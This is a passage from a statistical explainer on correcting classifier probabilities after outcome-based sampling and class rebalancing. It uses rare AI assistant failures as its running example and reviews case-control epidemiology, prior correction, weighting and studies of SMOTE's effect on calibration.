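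The usual remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides all log-odds by a number T fitted on held-out labelled data. Here T = 6.8 reduces the log-odds of 20 to 2.94, a probability of 95%, and subtracting 6.9 then gives the correct 1.9%. The division has to come first, because otherwise it would also shrink the prevalence correction and give 87%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also notes that deep networks are often overconfident and need calibrating to bring their outputs closer to the real probabilities.

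A temperature of 6.8 is plausible. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. These models had not been trained on the task, so extreme scores can have causes other than overfitting to a training set.

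Neither temperature scaling nor the formula can change a probability of exactly zero. Jev gave the correct answer zero probability in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset. Iqbal and colleagues point out that rescaling probabilities leaves those zeros in place.

### Recalibrating on labelled deployment data

If the developer can label a random sample of deployment conversations, they can learn the whole correction from that sample. The main methods differ in how flexibly they can reshape the scores.

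| Method | Fitted map | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | log-odds ÷ T | Scores that are all too extreme or too cautious | A wrong prevalence |
| Intercept-only recalibration | log-odds + a | A wrong prevalence | Scores that are too extreme or too cautious |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | b × log-odds + a | Both of the above | Errors that vary along the scale in other ways |
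| Isotonic regression | Any step function that never falls | Any distortion that keeps the order | A wrong order |

*Intercept-only recalibration* chooses the constant a so that the predicted probabilities in the labelled sample add up to the number of failures found there. Like the prior-shift adjustment, it shifts only the intercept, and sampling by outcome affects a logistic regression in the same way. In the running example, a should be near −6.9. A very different value would be evidence that the developer has the prevalence wrong, that selection depended on more than the label, or that the scores were poorly calibrated to begin with.

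*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the model's score. John Platt designed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number, but developers often apply it to probabilities. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) proves that applying it to probabilities cannot correct a model that is perfectly calibrated on undersampled data. Between scores of 0.99 and 0.999, the true log-odds rise by 2.3, as much as between 0.5 and 0.91, but Platt scaling on raw probabilities treats the first gap as 0.009 and the second as 0.41. In the paper's simulations, it severely underestimated the risk of the cases most likely to be positive.

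Using log-odds as the input solves this, since b = 1 and a = log β reproduce the undersampling formula exactly. Raw probabilities work better as the input for models whose scores are too close to 0.5 in a particular S-shaped pattern. If a developer can't tell which pattern applies, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log-odds instead of a straight line.

*Isotonic regression* sorts the labelled cases from lowest to highest score and gives each a starting value of 1 for a failure or 0 for a non-failure. Wherever a group of cases has a lower average than the group just below it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their combined average. For example, outcomes of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The last value stays at 1 because the highest-scoring case in the sample happened to be a failure. Every conversation scoring at least as high then gets a probability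 of 100%, which is a danger when failures are rare.

How well any of these methods work depends largely on the number of labelled failures. With 100 failures, roughly what 100,000 random labels would yield in the running example, even intercept-only recalibration, which fits a single constant, leaves the odds uncertain by about 10% or more. More flexible methods need more failures. Phelps and colleagues simulated data in which 22 in 10,000 cases were positive and applied each method to scores that were perfect for the undersampled data. With 100,000 labelled cases, or about 220 positives, the root mean square error was 1.8 in 10,000 for Platt scaling on log-odds and 8.2 in 10,000 for isotonic regression. With a million cases, the errors fell to 0.6 and 4.1.

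The formula needed no labels and made no error on those perfect scores. But when the researchers made the scores too extreme, its typical error was 88 in 10,000, four times the average risk. Platt scaling on log-odds kept the error to 4.5 in 10,000 with 100,000 labels. Isotonic regression gave the same estimates as before because it uses only the order of the scores. These simulated models had errors of a simple, known shape, so the figures are a better guide to the methods' relative weaknesses than to the size of errors in practice.

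A developer with few random labels can use the held-out part of the enriched set, which has plenty of failures, to check whether the scores are too extreme. The formula then corrects for the change in prevalence, and the developer can use the random labels to check the total number of failures. This approach needs far fewer random labels than learning everything from random traffic, but it assumes that examples were selected for the enriched set by label alone, an assumption that learning directly from deployment data does not require.

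### Language models as classifiers

Many developers now detect failures by asking a general-purpose language model whether a conversation contains one. A model not trained on the task has no training prevalence, so there are no sample prior odds to put into the formula.

Iqbal and colleagues tried a substitute they call an *implicit prior*, the average of the model's own predictions on a set of unlabelled examples. They resampled five public datasets to change how common each class was, estimated the new class shares from unlabelled data, and adjusted Jev's predictions to match. Calibration error fell by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 on hate speech, where it had been worst. The changes on the other three datasets were not statistically significant. Recalibration with labelled examples reduced the error much further.

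An implicit prior can reflect a model's bias as much as the data. If a model calls too many harmless messages hateful, its average prediction will overstate how common hate speech is. Dividing by that average may remove some of the bias, but individual probabilities can still be wrong. Iqbal and colleagues concluded that, for the models they tested, prevalence shift mattered less than the calibration errors already present without it. Most of the shifts they studied were far smaller than a change from 50% to 0.1%, so that conclusion may not hold for rare failures.

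Safety filters often lack the labelled data needed for temperature scaling. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) raises this problem and considers a method that needs no labels. The method gives the filter a meaningless input, such as "N/A" or a blank, and uses the resulting score to estimate how biased the filter is toward one answer. Correcting for that estimate can reduce the bias, but it doesn't account for how common harmful content is in deployment.

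Labels from a balanced test set don't contain that information either. Hu found that a single temperature per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and suggested that this would give calibrated thresholds in deployment. If the temperature is fitted on balanced data, the thresholds are calibrated only where about half of the content is harmful. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged however rare harm is in deployment, so the prior-shift adjustment is still needed afterwards.

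The share of harmful content also affects which filter looks best. Weighting misses and false alarms equally, Hu found that one of the larger models had the lowest overall error on balanced data. When at most 5% of content was harmful, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall error despite missing 54% of harmful content, because it rarely flags anything. The comparison used each model's default decisions, and a stricter threshold on one of the others might have done as well or better.

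Little of this work tests prevalences as low as one in 1,000. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) evaluates classifiers built on BERT and two similar language models, using test samples whose prevalence is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Only about one sample in 100 would have a prevalence below 1%, and only about one in 1,000 would have a prevalence below 0.1%.

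## Case-control studies: how epidemiology learned to sample by outcome

For decades, epidemiologists have studied outcomes as rare as one in 1,000. Following healthy people until enough of them fall ill can take years and a huge number of participants, so researchers often start from the outcome. In a *case-control study*, they take people who already have a disease (the *cases*), choose a sample of people who don't (the *controls*), and compare how common an earlier exposure, such as smoking, was in each group. The enriched set of 1,000 failures and 1,000 non-failures has the same design, because its examples were also selected by label.

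### What survives sampling by outcome

In the running example, the exposure is a long task in which the assistant uses tools. As before, 50,000 of the million conversations are long tasks, and they contain 800 of the 1,000 failures. A random draw of 1,000 non-failures should include about 49 long tasks.

| | Failures | Non-failures in all traffic | Non-failures in the enriched set |
|---|---|---|---|
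| Long tasks | 800 | 49,200 | 49 |
| Other conversations | 200 | 949,800 | 951 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 |

In all traffic, 1.6% of long tasks fail, compared with 0.021% of other conversations, a ratio of 76. In the enriched set, the failure rates are 94% (800 of 849) and 17% (200 of 1,151), a ratio of 5.4. The enriched set's rates and their ratio depend on how many non-failures the developer kept.

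The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of risks. In all traffic it is (800/49,200) / (200/949,800), or 77.2. In the enriched set it is (800/49) / (200/951), or 77.6. The small difference comes from rounding 49.2 long tasks down to 49. Keeping one non-failure in 999 divides both 49,200 and 949,800 by 999, and the two divisions cancel.

Comparing exposures gives the same odds ratio. The odds that a failure was a long task are 800 to 200, the odds that a non-failure was a long task are 49 to 951, and dividing the first by the second gives 77.6. A study that looks back at past exposures can therefore measure how an exposure relates to risk. Jerome Cornfield pointed out in 1951 that when a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the *risk ratio*, which is the figure most people want. Here the odds ratio is 77.2 and the risk ratio is 76.0.

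The odds ratio does not approximate the risk ratio well when outcomes are common. Risks of 40% and 20% have a risk ratio of 2 but an odds ratio of 2.7. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, add that a ratio alone does not show how large the risks are, and that knowing the share of cases in the population is enough to recover them. Long tasks make up 80% of the failures and 4.9% of the sampled non-failures. With a failure rate of 0.1%, Bayes' rule gives the correct risk for long tasks, 1.6%. A developer who knew only that the failure rate was between 0.05% and 0.2% could still put the risk for long tasks between 0.8% and 3.2%.

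### Logistic regression: only the intercept moves

A model of failures usually has many features, and a table with a cell for every combination of them would soon be mostly empty. *Logistic regression* assumes instead that each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds:

log-odds of failure = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The constant α is the *intercept*. Each *slope* β is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so sampling by outcome should not change it either. J. A. Anderson showed in 1972 that this holds when the features take a limited set of values. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, extended the result to any features. Researchers can fit an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data as if they had followed people forward in time, and the odds ratios and their standard errors will be right in large samples.

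Multiplying all the odds by 999 adds the same 6.91 to every log-odds, so a regression can account for the change by shifting only its intercept. With long tasks as the only feature, the intercept is −8.47 in all traffic and −1.56 in the enriched set, and the slope is 4.35 in both.

### Prior correction

Political scientists who study war have the same problem as epidemiologists. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, assembled a record of every pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. Of its 303,814 entries, only 1,042 (0.34%) were pairs at war. Many of the others were pairs like Burkina Faso and St Lucia, which have little to do with each other. Researchers built such large datasets because they feared having too few wars, but they could collect only a few crude variables for each pair. Some kept just the pairs they considered politically relevant,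 but that changed the population their conclusions applied to.

King and Zeng proposed keeping every war and a small random sample of the peaceful entries. They wrote that dropping nearly 300,000 peaceful entries would have only a minor effect on the substantive conclusions. Someone adding new variables would save about 99% of the costs that grow with the number of entries. They thought collecting more than about two to five non-events per event would seldom be worthwhile, which here means 2,000 to 5,000 of the 302,772 peaceful entries. They advised starting with equal numbers of events and non-events, then adding non-events until the confidence intervals were narrow enough.

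The intercept then needs what they call *prior correction*:

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))].

Here τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. In the running example, τ is 0.001 and ȳ is 0.5, so we subtract ln 999, or 6.9, and the intercept falls from −1.56 to −8.47. For the war data with equal numbers of events and non-events, we would subtract 5.7. The slopes need no change. This is the prior-shift adjustment from the previous section, applied once to the intercept instead of to each prediction.

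### Prior correction or weighting

Charles Manski and Steven Lerman published an alternative in 1977 for economists studying people's choices. It multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by its importance weight, which in the running example is 0.002 for a failure and 1.998 for a non-failure.

With long tasks as the only feature, the two methods give the same answer, because the regression can match any pair of risks. With more features, they can differ. If the log-odds are a sum of separate effects, both methods approach the true coefficients as the sample grows. Alastair Scott and Chris Wild found in 1986 that prior correction needs less data to estimate them equally well, although King and Zeng describe the difference as small. Yu Xie and Manski showed in 1989 that weighting is more robust if the model has the wrong form.

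*Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) uses a made-up example to show how much it can matter when a regression model has the wrong form. Half of a population eats oatmeal, and a tenth has a family history of a rare disease. Among people with a family history, oatmeal raises the risk from about 2% to about 27%. Among everyone else, it lowers the risk from 0.7% to almost nothing. A regression that allows only one effect for oatmeal cannot represent both effects, so its estimate is a compromise between them.

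The fitted odds ratio for oatmeal is about 4 in the full population, which suggests that oatmeal is dangerous, but 0.44 in a case-control sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which suggests that it protects. Correcting the intercept cannot fix this because the slope changed. Logistic regression gives the most weight to people whose probability of being sick is near 50%, where a small change in log-odds changes the probability most. In the full population, those are the oatmeal eaters with a family history. Equal sampling raises everyone's odds, so people without a family history have much more influence on the fit.

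Weighting would restore the full-population answer of about 4, but that answer is still wrong for the 90% of people without a family history. Only a model with a separate oatmeal effect for each group would be right about everyone. The full-population fit is also not always more useful than the unweighted fit. In the running example, equal sampling makes the regression concentrate on conversations whose true probability of failure is near 0.1%, and a developer who plans to flag conversations at about that level might prefer the unweighted fit. Fithian and Hastie expect a model fitted around the threshold that matters to be better there, given enough data.

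They also measured the trade-off in simulations. In one, 1% of cases were positive, the model had the wrong form, and each method used about 2,000 cases. With prior correction, the coefficients had a squared bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.043, for a total error of 0.19. With weighting, the squared bias was 0.023 and the variance was 0.16, for a nearly equal total of 0.18. In another simulation, with a correct model and 50 features, weighting had about two and a half times the total error of prior correction. More data reduces the variance but not the bias from a wrong model, so weighting has its clearest advantage in large samples.

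King and Zeng recommend prior correction for researchers who are confident that their model has the right variables and form, and weighting for everyone else. They warn that the usual standard errors are badly wrong for weighted data, and that the error grows as researchers drop more non-events. For example, software that treats a weight of 999 as 999 separate conversations would give the odds ratio for long tasks a 95% interval of 66 to 90, but the correct interval, based on 1,000 sampled non-failures, is about 56 to 107. *Robust standard errors*, which most statistical packages offer, largely solve this problem.

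### Too few events is a separate problem

Prior correction removes an error caused by how the researcher chose the sample. Another error occurs even in random samples, because logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of events when there are few of them.

Suppose failures usually score higher than non-failures on some measure. Ten failures will probably not include one of the unusual low-scoring ones, whereas thousands of non-failures show clearly how high a non-failure can score. The fitted boundary between the two groups therefore tends to lie too far toward the failures. For a simple model with one feature and a known slope, King and Zeng derive a rough formula for the bias in the intercept:

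bias ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / [nπ̄(1 − π̄)],

where n is the sample size and π̄ is the average probability of an event. When events are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. Ten failures among 10,000 random conversations give a bias of −0.05, which makes the estimated odds about 5% too low. Ten failures among a million conversations give the same bias, and 1,000 failures among a million give a bias of only −0.0005.

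So the number of events matters far more than their share, which is a fair objection to describing the problem as one of rare events. King and Zeng warn that no sample is large enough to avoid the problem if events are sufficiently rare. In their simulation of 20,000 observations, their method and the standard one differed by up to 1.8 percentage points in the estimated risk. But that sample contained only about 30 events (0.15%). Even with ten failures, the 5% bias is small compared with the sampling error, since the standard error of the log-odds would be about 0.32, six times the bias.

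King and Zeng also found that the usual way of turning coefficients into probabilities underestimates small probabilities, because it treats the estimated coefficients as exact. Averaging over the uncertainty in the coefficients moves every probability toward 50%, which raises small ones. With the ten failures above, an estimate of 0.1% would become about 0.105%. The adjustment adds a little bias, but it reduced the overall error in their simulations.

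David Firth's 1993 method deals with the bias while fitting the model. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most likely. Firth's method adds a penalty,

penalised log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ ln |I(β)|,

where |I(β)| is the determinant of the *information matrix*, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The penalty pulls the estimates away from extremes, and its influence fades as data accumulate. King and Zeng compared it with their own bias correction and found that the answers almost always differed by less than half a percent.

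Firth's method also gives a finite estimate in cases where ordinary logistic regression does not. Suppose a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains 500 long tasks, and all ten failures are among them. Ordinary logistic regression then estimates an infinite odds ratio. With a single yes-or-no feature, Firth's penalty is equivalent to adding half a conversation to each cell of the table, which gives an odds ratio of about 407. This estimate is usable, but it is still far from the true value of 77, and its confidence interval would be very wide.

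Allison, in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, suggests that a case could be made for always using such a penalty, whatever the sample size. The penalty adds almost no computing time, but it often makes almost no difference. One reader of his article described a dataset of 20 million observations, about 5% of them events. With about a million events, the bias is less than one part in a million by the formula above.

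Small-sample methods do not replace the correction for sampling. A developer who fits the enriched set with Firth's penalty still has to subtract 6.9 from the intercept. The penalty corrects an error of perhaps a few percent in the odds, while the sampling has multiplied the odds by 999.

### Choosing the wrong controls

Everything so far assumes that the controls are a random sample of the people without the disease. King and Zeng describe what they call the classic mistake of comparing all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The patients all sought care, found the right specialist and took the right tests. Any trait that makes people more likely to do those things would look like a risk factor for cancer.

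The equivalent in the running example would be to collect failures from all traffic but non-failures only from a coding product, where 30% of conversations are long tasks. The odds that a non-failure was a long task would be 30 to 70 instead of 49 to 951, and the odds ratio would be 9 instead of 77. Collecting more non-failures from the same product would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Weighting by class would not help either, because it corrects the total number of non-failures but not the share of them that are long tasks.

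One remedy for the hospital study is to take the controls from people who had the same liver test but did not have cancer. This makes the comparison fair, but only for people who seek care and have similar symptoms. Another remedy is to measure whatever led people to the hospital and include it in the model. King and Zeng point out that this mistake is easier to avoid when researchers start from a complete list, as they can with countries. A developer with full logs has the same advantage if the non-failures come from the same logs as the failures.

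Timing can cause the same kind of mismatch. Epidemiologists often use *density sampling*, matching each case with controls drawn from everyone who was still at risk when that case occurred. This keeps calendar time from distorting the comparison. King and Zeng report that groups of only about six people, including the case, can give estimates nearly as precise as the full data would. A developer with failures spread over a year could match each one with a few non-failures from the same hour. To recover absolute risks, the developer would then need to know what fraction of each hour's conversations the sample included.

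A few undetected cases among the controls do much less harm. If the developer drew controls from all conversations without checking their labels, about one in 1,000 controls would be a failure. The expected result would be (800/200) / (50,000/950,000) = 76.0, which equals the risk ratio. But the researcher has to know which design was used, because the odds ratio and the risk ratio differ greatly when the outcome is common.

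### How many non-events to keep when the data are plentiful

Case-control sampling is also useful when every label is already available but computing time is limited. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that as events become rarer, the precision of a logistic regression depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. In one simulation, the data grew from 1,000 observations to a million, while the expected number of events grew only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell by a factor of nine, close to the eightfold growth in events.

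Most non-events can therefore be dropped, but how many depends on the features. For a single yes-or-no feature, the variance of the log odds ratio is roughly the sum of one divided by each of the four counts in the table. In the enriched set, that is 1/800 + 1/200 + 1/49 + 1/951. The 1/49 term, which comes from the long tasks among the non-failures, makes up about three-quarters of the total. The table treats the million conversations as a sample of continuing traffic.

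| Sample | Long tasks among the non-failures | Variance relative to all the data | Range for about 95% of odds ratio estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, 1,000 non-failures | 49 | 4.4 | 56 to 107 |
| All failures, 5,000 non-failures | 246 | 1.7 | 63 to 94 |
| All failures, 25,000 non-failures | 1,231 | 1.1 | 65 to 91 |
| All failures, all 999,000 non-failures | 49,200 | 1 | 66 to 90 |
| Local case-control sample, 987 of each | 787 | 2.0 | 62 to 96 |

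Wang's theorems fit this pattern. If the remaining non-events still greatly outnumber the events, the loss of precision disappears in large samples, but cutting them to the same number as the events loses information. In a simulation with 100,000 observations and about 400 events, keeping more than a tenth of the non-events, or about 25 per event, was almost as good as keeping them all. King and Zeng suggested only two to five per event, but for data that are expensive to collect. If the non-failures already have labels, as they do in the running example, there is little reason to keep only 1,000 of them.

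Wang also proves that prior correction is at least as precise as weighting on such samples when the model is correct. Duplicating events adds no information and can lose some. Giving each event a random number of extra copies, one on average, raised the variance by 25% even after weighting. Giving every event exactly one extra copy, and each of the two copies half the weight, would reproduce the original fit.

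The last row of the table shows a more efficient design from Fithian and Hastie, who noticed that most non-events are so easy to predict that a model learns almost nothing from them. *Local case-control sampling* starts from a *pilot* model, such as yesterday's version, that gives each case a rough probability p̃ of being an event. It keeps each event with probability 1 − p̃ and each non-event with probability p̃, so a case is more likely to be kept if the pilot gave its actual outcome a low probability. In the running example, each successful long task has a 1.6% chance of being kept, and any other successful conversation has a chance of about one in 4,750. The sample contains 787 failures and 787 successes among long tasks, and 200 of each among other conversations.

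Selection now depends on both the features and the label, which usually makes a correction impossible. Here it is possible because the selection probabilities are known. Sampling multiplies the odds of an event by (1 − p̃)/p̃, the inverse of the pilot model's odds, so it subtracts the pilot's log-odds from the true log-odds. Adding the pilot's coefficients to those fitted on the sample reverses this.

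If the model is correct and the pilot is accurate and was fitted to separate data, local sampling has exactly twice the variance of a regression on all the data, however small the sample is. Multiplying the selection probabilities by five, and weighting the observations whose probability would exceed 1, reduces the extra variance from 100% to 20% but makes the sample about three times as large. If the model has the wrong form, local sampling still approaches the full-population answer as long as the pilot does. In the simulation where prior correction and weighting had total errors of 0.19 and 0.18, local sampling had an error of 0.03.

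Fithian and Hastie also tried local case-control sampling on 350,000 web pages, about 60% of them spam. Ordinary case-control sampling offered little benefit because the classes were nearly balanced, but local sampling could still help because most pages were easy to classify. Local sampling gave roughly twice the variance of fitting to the full data, and ordinary case-control sampling gave roughly five times. These results were slightly worse than the theory predicts, but close to it.

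Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, adapt the idea to neural networks. They keep every event and sample non-events more often when a pilot model assigns them a higher risk. During training, they add −ln s to the model's log-odds, where s is the chance that a non-event with those features had of entering the sample. Weighting would instead multiply a sampled non-event's influence by 1/s. If that chance is one in 10,000, the weight is 10,000 but the correction adds only 9.2 to the log-odds, so a single unlikely selection cannot dominate the fit.

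They tested this on more than 0.3 trillion advertising records with about one click for every 80 non-clicks. Correcting the log-odds produced better rankings of new records than weighting. Choosing non-clicks by predicted risk clearly beat choosing them at random when 1% to 5% of the records remained, but the advantage was smaller when less than 1% remained. The differences in AUC were small, although the researchers say that a gain of 0.0005 can bring in significant revenue at that scale.

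Their theory assumes that the model is correct and that events are rare at every value of the features. Wang and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which could be rare in a population but common among people living with someone who had tested positive. An AI assistant that fails on most requests of one kind would also break the second assumption. The non-failures of that kind would be few and informative, so a developer would do better to keep them all and record their selection probabilities as 1.

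## Simulations and retrained clinical models: what balancing does to calibration

Epidemiologists sample by outcome to save money, and then correct for the sampling. People who build prediction models often have all the data already and balance them anyway, hoping the model will learn the rare class better. They seldom check how balancing affects the predicted probabilities. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* examined the full text of 110 papers that applied balancing to a practical problem, and only two assessed calibration.

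### Three ways to balance a dataset

*Random undersampling* discards common cases until the two classes are equal in size, as the developer did to make the enriched set. *Random oversampling* keeps every case and draws rare ones again and again until they match the common ones, so each failure would appear about 999 times. (A later section covers the memorisation this can cause.)

SMOTE also keeps every case, but it adds synthetic rare cases instead of copies. Each one lies between two real ones:

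new case = x + λ(x′ − x).

Here x is a real rare case, x′ is one of its nearest neighbours among the rare cases (usually from the nearest five), and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one failure has 4 tool calls and 200 words, and a neighbouring failure has 12 tool calls and 1,000 words. With λ = 0.25, SMOTE adds a failure with 6 tool calls and 400 words, whether or not real conversations like that tend to fail.

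### Logistic regression: higher probabilities, no better ranking

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tried all three methods on logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and an outcome that affected 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. For each scenario, they generated 2,000 training sets and tested the models on 100,000 new patients with the original outcome rate.

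Their main measure was the *calibration intercept*, the constant that must be added to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. It should be 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high. Balancing multiplies the predicted odds by the number of non-events per event, so in theory the intercept is about −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6 at the three outcome rates. After balancing, the median intercepts were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, respectively. Without balancing, they stayed between −0.05 and 0.03.

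Balancing did not improve the ranking of patients. The median AUC was never higher with balancing than without it, and undersampling often reduced the AUC. With 2,500 patients and a 1% outcome rate, undersampling leaves about 50 patients for training.

The researchers then recalibrated the balanced models by refitting only the intercept on the original training data. This brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where an unpenalised model had 24 predictors and about 50 patients. Refitting the intercept could not correct the *calibration slope*, the number by which the log-odds must be multiplied to make them neither too extreme nor too moderate, which is ideally 1. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, produced slopes below 1, so high predicted risks were too high and low ones too low even after the average was right.

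The same pattern appeared in data from 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovary, about 20% of them malignant. The calibration intercept was about 0.06 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The training set had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so the expected intercept after balancing is ln(518/2,177), or −1.44. The average AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whatever the method.

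At a threshold of 50%, the standard model without balancing detected only 31% of the cancers. The balanced models detected 69% to 75%, with specificities of 74% to 78%. Lowering the standard model's threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training set, gave sensitivity and specificity in the same ranges.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also calculated *net benefit*, which counts the patients correctly selected for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each one selected unnecessarily. If doctors treat patients whose risk is 30% or more, each unnecessary treatment cancels 3/7 of a correct one. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better. This harm comes from using the models' unadjusted probabilities, and adjusting them first should remove much of it.

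### Ten clinical datasets

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, checked whether these results hold for real patients and more complex models. They used ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes that affected between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. For several published models, they invited the original developers to retrain the model, changing only the class balance. The test data kept their natural balance.

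The median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.010 for SMOTE. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), worsened, rising by a median of 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method. These increases are large for rare outcomes. If 5% of patients have an outcome, predicting a 5% risk for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.0475.

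The one clear gain in ranking came from a model that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

The calibration intercepts from five of the models also show when the prior-shift adjustment could have worked. The "expected" column is calculated from the class balance alone.

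| Model and outcome | Expected | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coronary artery disease | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Small neural network, self-reported diabetes | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Gradient boosting with three features, sepsis survival | +2.53 | −0.46 | +2.54 | +2.53 | +2.54 |
| XGBoost, undiagnosed diabetes | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
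| Gradient boosting with many features, death within 48 hours | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

(The sepsis values are positive because that model predicts survival, which is the common outcome. XGBoost is a kind of gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.)

Undersampling left the intercept close to the expected value in every row. Oversampling and SMOTE did the same for logistic regression and for the boosted model with three features, but they had far less effect on the boosted model in the last row. Subtracting the full 3.03 from that model's log-odds after SMOTE would have made its predictions much too low.

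A likely explanation is that oversampling keeps all the common cases, so a flexible model with detailed features can assign a high risk to the small region around each copied case and leave its other predictions almost unchanged. When the only features are age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes, many patients look identical, so the model can't isolate the copies. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the rows come from different datasets and differently tuned models.

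### Why the usual adjustment fails after SMOTE

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* tested the adjustment directly on five public datasets, with between 1.9 and 70 common cases per rare one. It used two *tree ensembles*, models that combine many decision trees. One was gradient boosting, and the other was random forests, which average the predictions of separately grown trees. The main measure was *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across ten bands of predictions, with more weight given to bands with more cases.

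| Training method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

For gradient boosting trained with SMOTE, the prior-shift adjustment changed the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a dataset of adults' incomes, the adjustment raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, fitted to held-out labelled data, reduced the average error to 0.026.

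The paper's explanation is that the adjustment assumes only the class shares have changed, whereas SMOTE also changes the distribution of features within the rare class. If x and x′ were two independently chosen rare cases, points placed a uniformly random fraction λ of the way from x to x′ would have two-thirds of the original variance, because the average of (1 − λ)² + λ² is 2/3. SMOTE instead chooses x′ from the nearest neighbours of x, which makes the shrinkage smaller, but the synthetic cases still fall inside the region that the real ones span.

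Sakho and Malherbe (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, proved that the density of SMOTE's synthetic cases approaches zero near the boundary of that region. This makes r(x) too high in the middle of the region and too low at its edges, so no single divisor can correct every prediction. They also proved that, with the default settings, the synthetic cases approach copies of real rare cases as the number of real rare cases grows, so the distortion should matter most when rare cases are few, which is when people are most likely to use SMOTE.

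This explanation may be incomplete, and the paper calls it a hypothesis. Random oversampling does not change what the rare class looks like on average, yet it raised the calibration error only to 0.064, while undersampling to the same 1:1 balance raised it to 0.186. Apparently the tree ensembles' predictions had not fully shifted to the new prevalence, as with the boosted model in the last row of the clinical table. Dividing their odds as if they had would overcorrect. The study tried the adjustment only after SMOTE; trying it after random oversampling would have helped separate the two explanations.

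Undersampling did worst on the dataset with 70 common cases per rare one, where calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. That dataset has only 34 rare cases, so undersampling left about 50 cases for training. As a control, the study trained a random forest on a balanced random sample of the same size and got an error of 0.397. It concluded that the extreme error came from having so few training cases.

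But the control sample was balanced too, so it reproduced the change in prevalence as well as the loss of data. A model that learned nothing from a balanced sample would give everyone a 50% risk, and because only 1.4% of cases were positive, its error would be about 0.49 whatever the sample size. With only 50 cases, the model probably couldn't learn enough to do much better. On the income dataset, where undersampling left about 3,000 training cases, the error still rose from 0.022 to 0.123, so lack of data is not the only problem.

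### Does recalibration repair the damage?

In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 scenarios, with 2,000 datasets each, and combined four balancing methods with six algorithms. No balanced model had better calibration on average than the models trained without balancing. They also found that recalibration often could not remove the harm from balancing, whereas *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* concludes that one recalibration step removes it.

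The two studies meant different things by recalibration. Carriero and colleagues refitted only the intercept, so whatever the balancing had done to the slope remained. These are the median slopes in a scenario where 2% of patients had the outcome:

| Algorithm | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
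| XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Support vector machine | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

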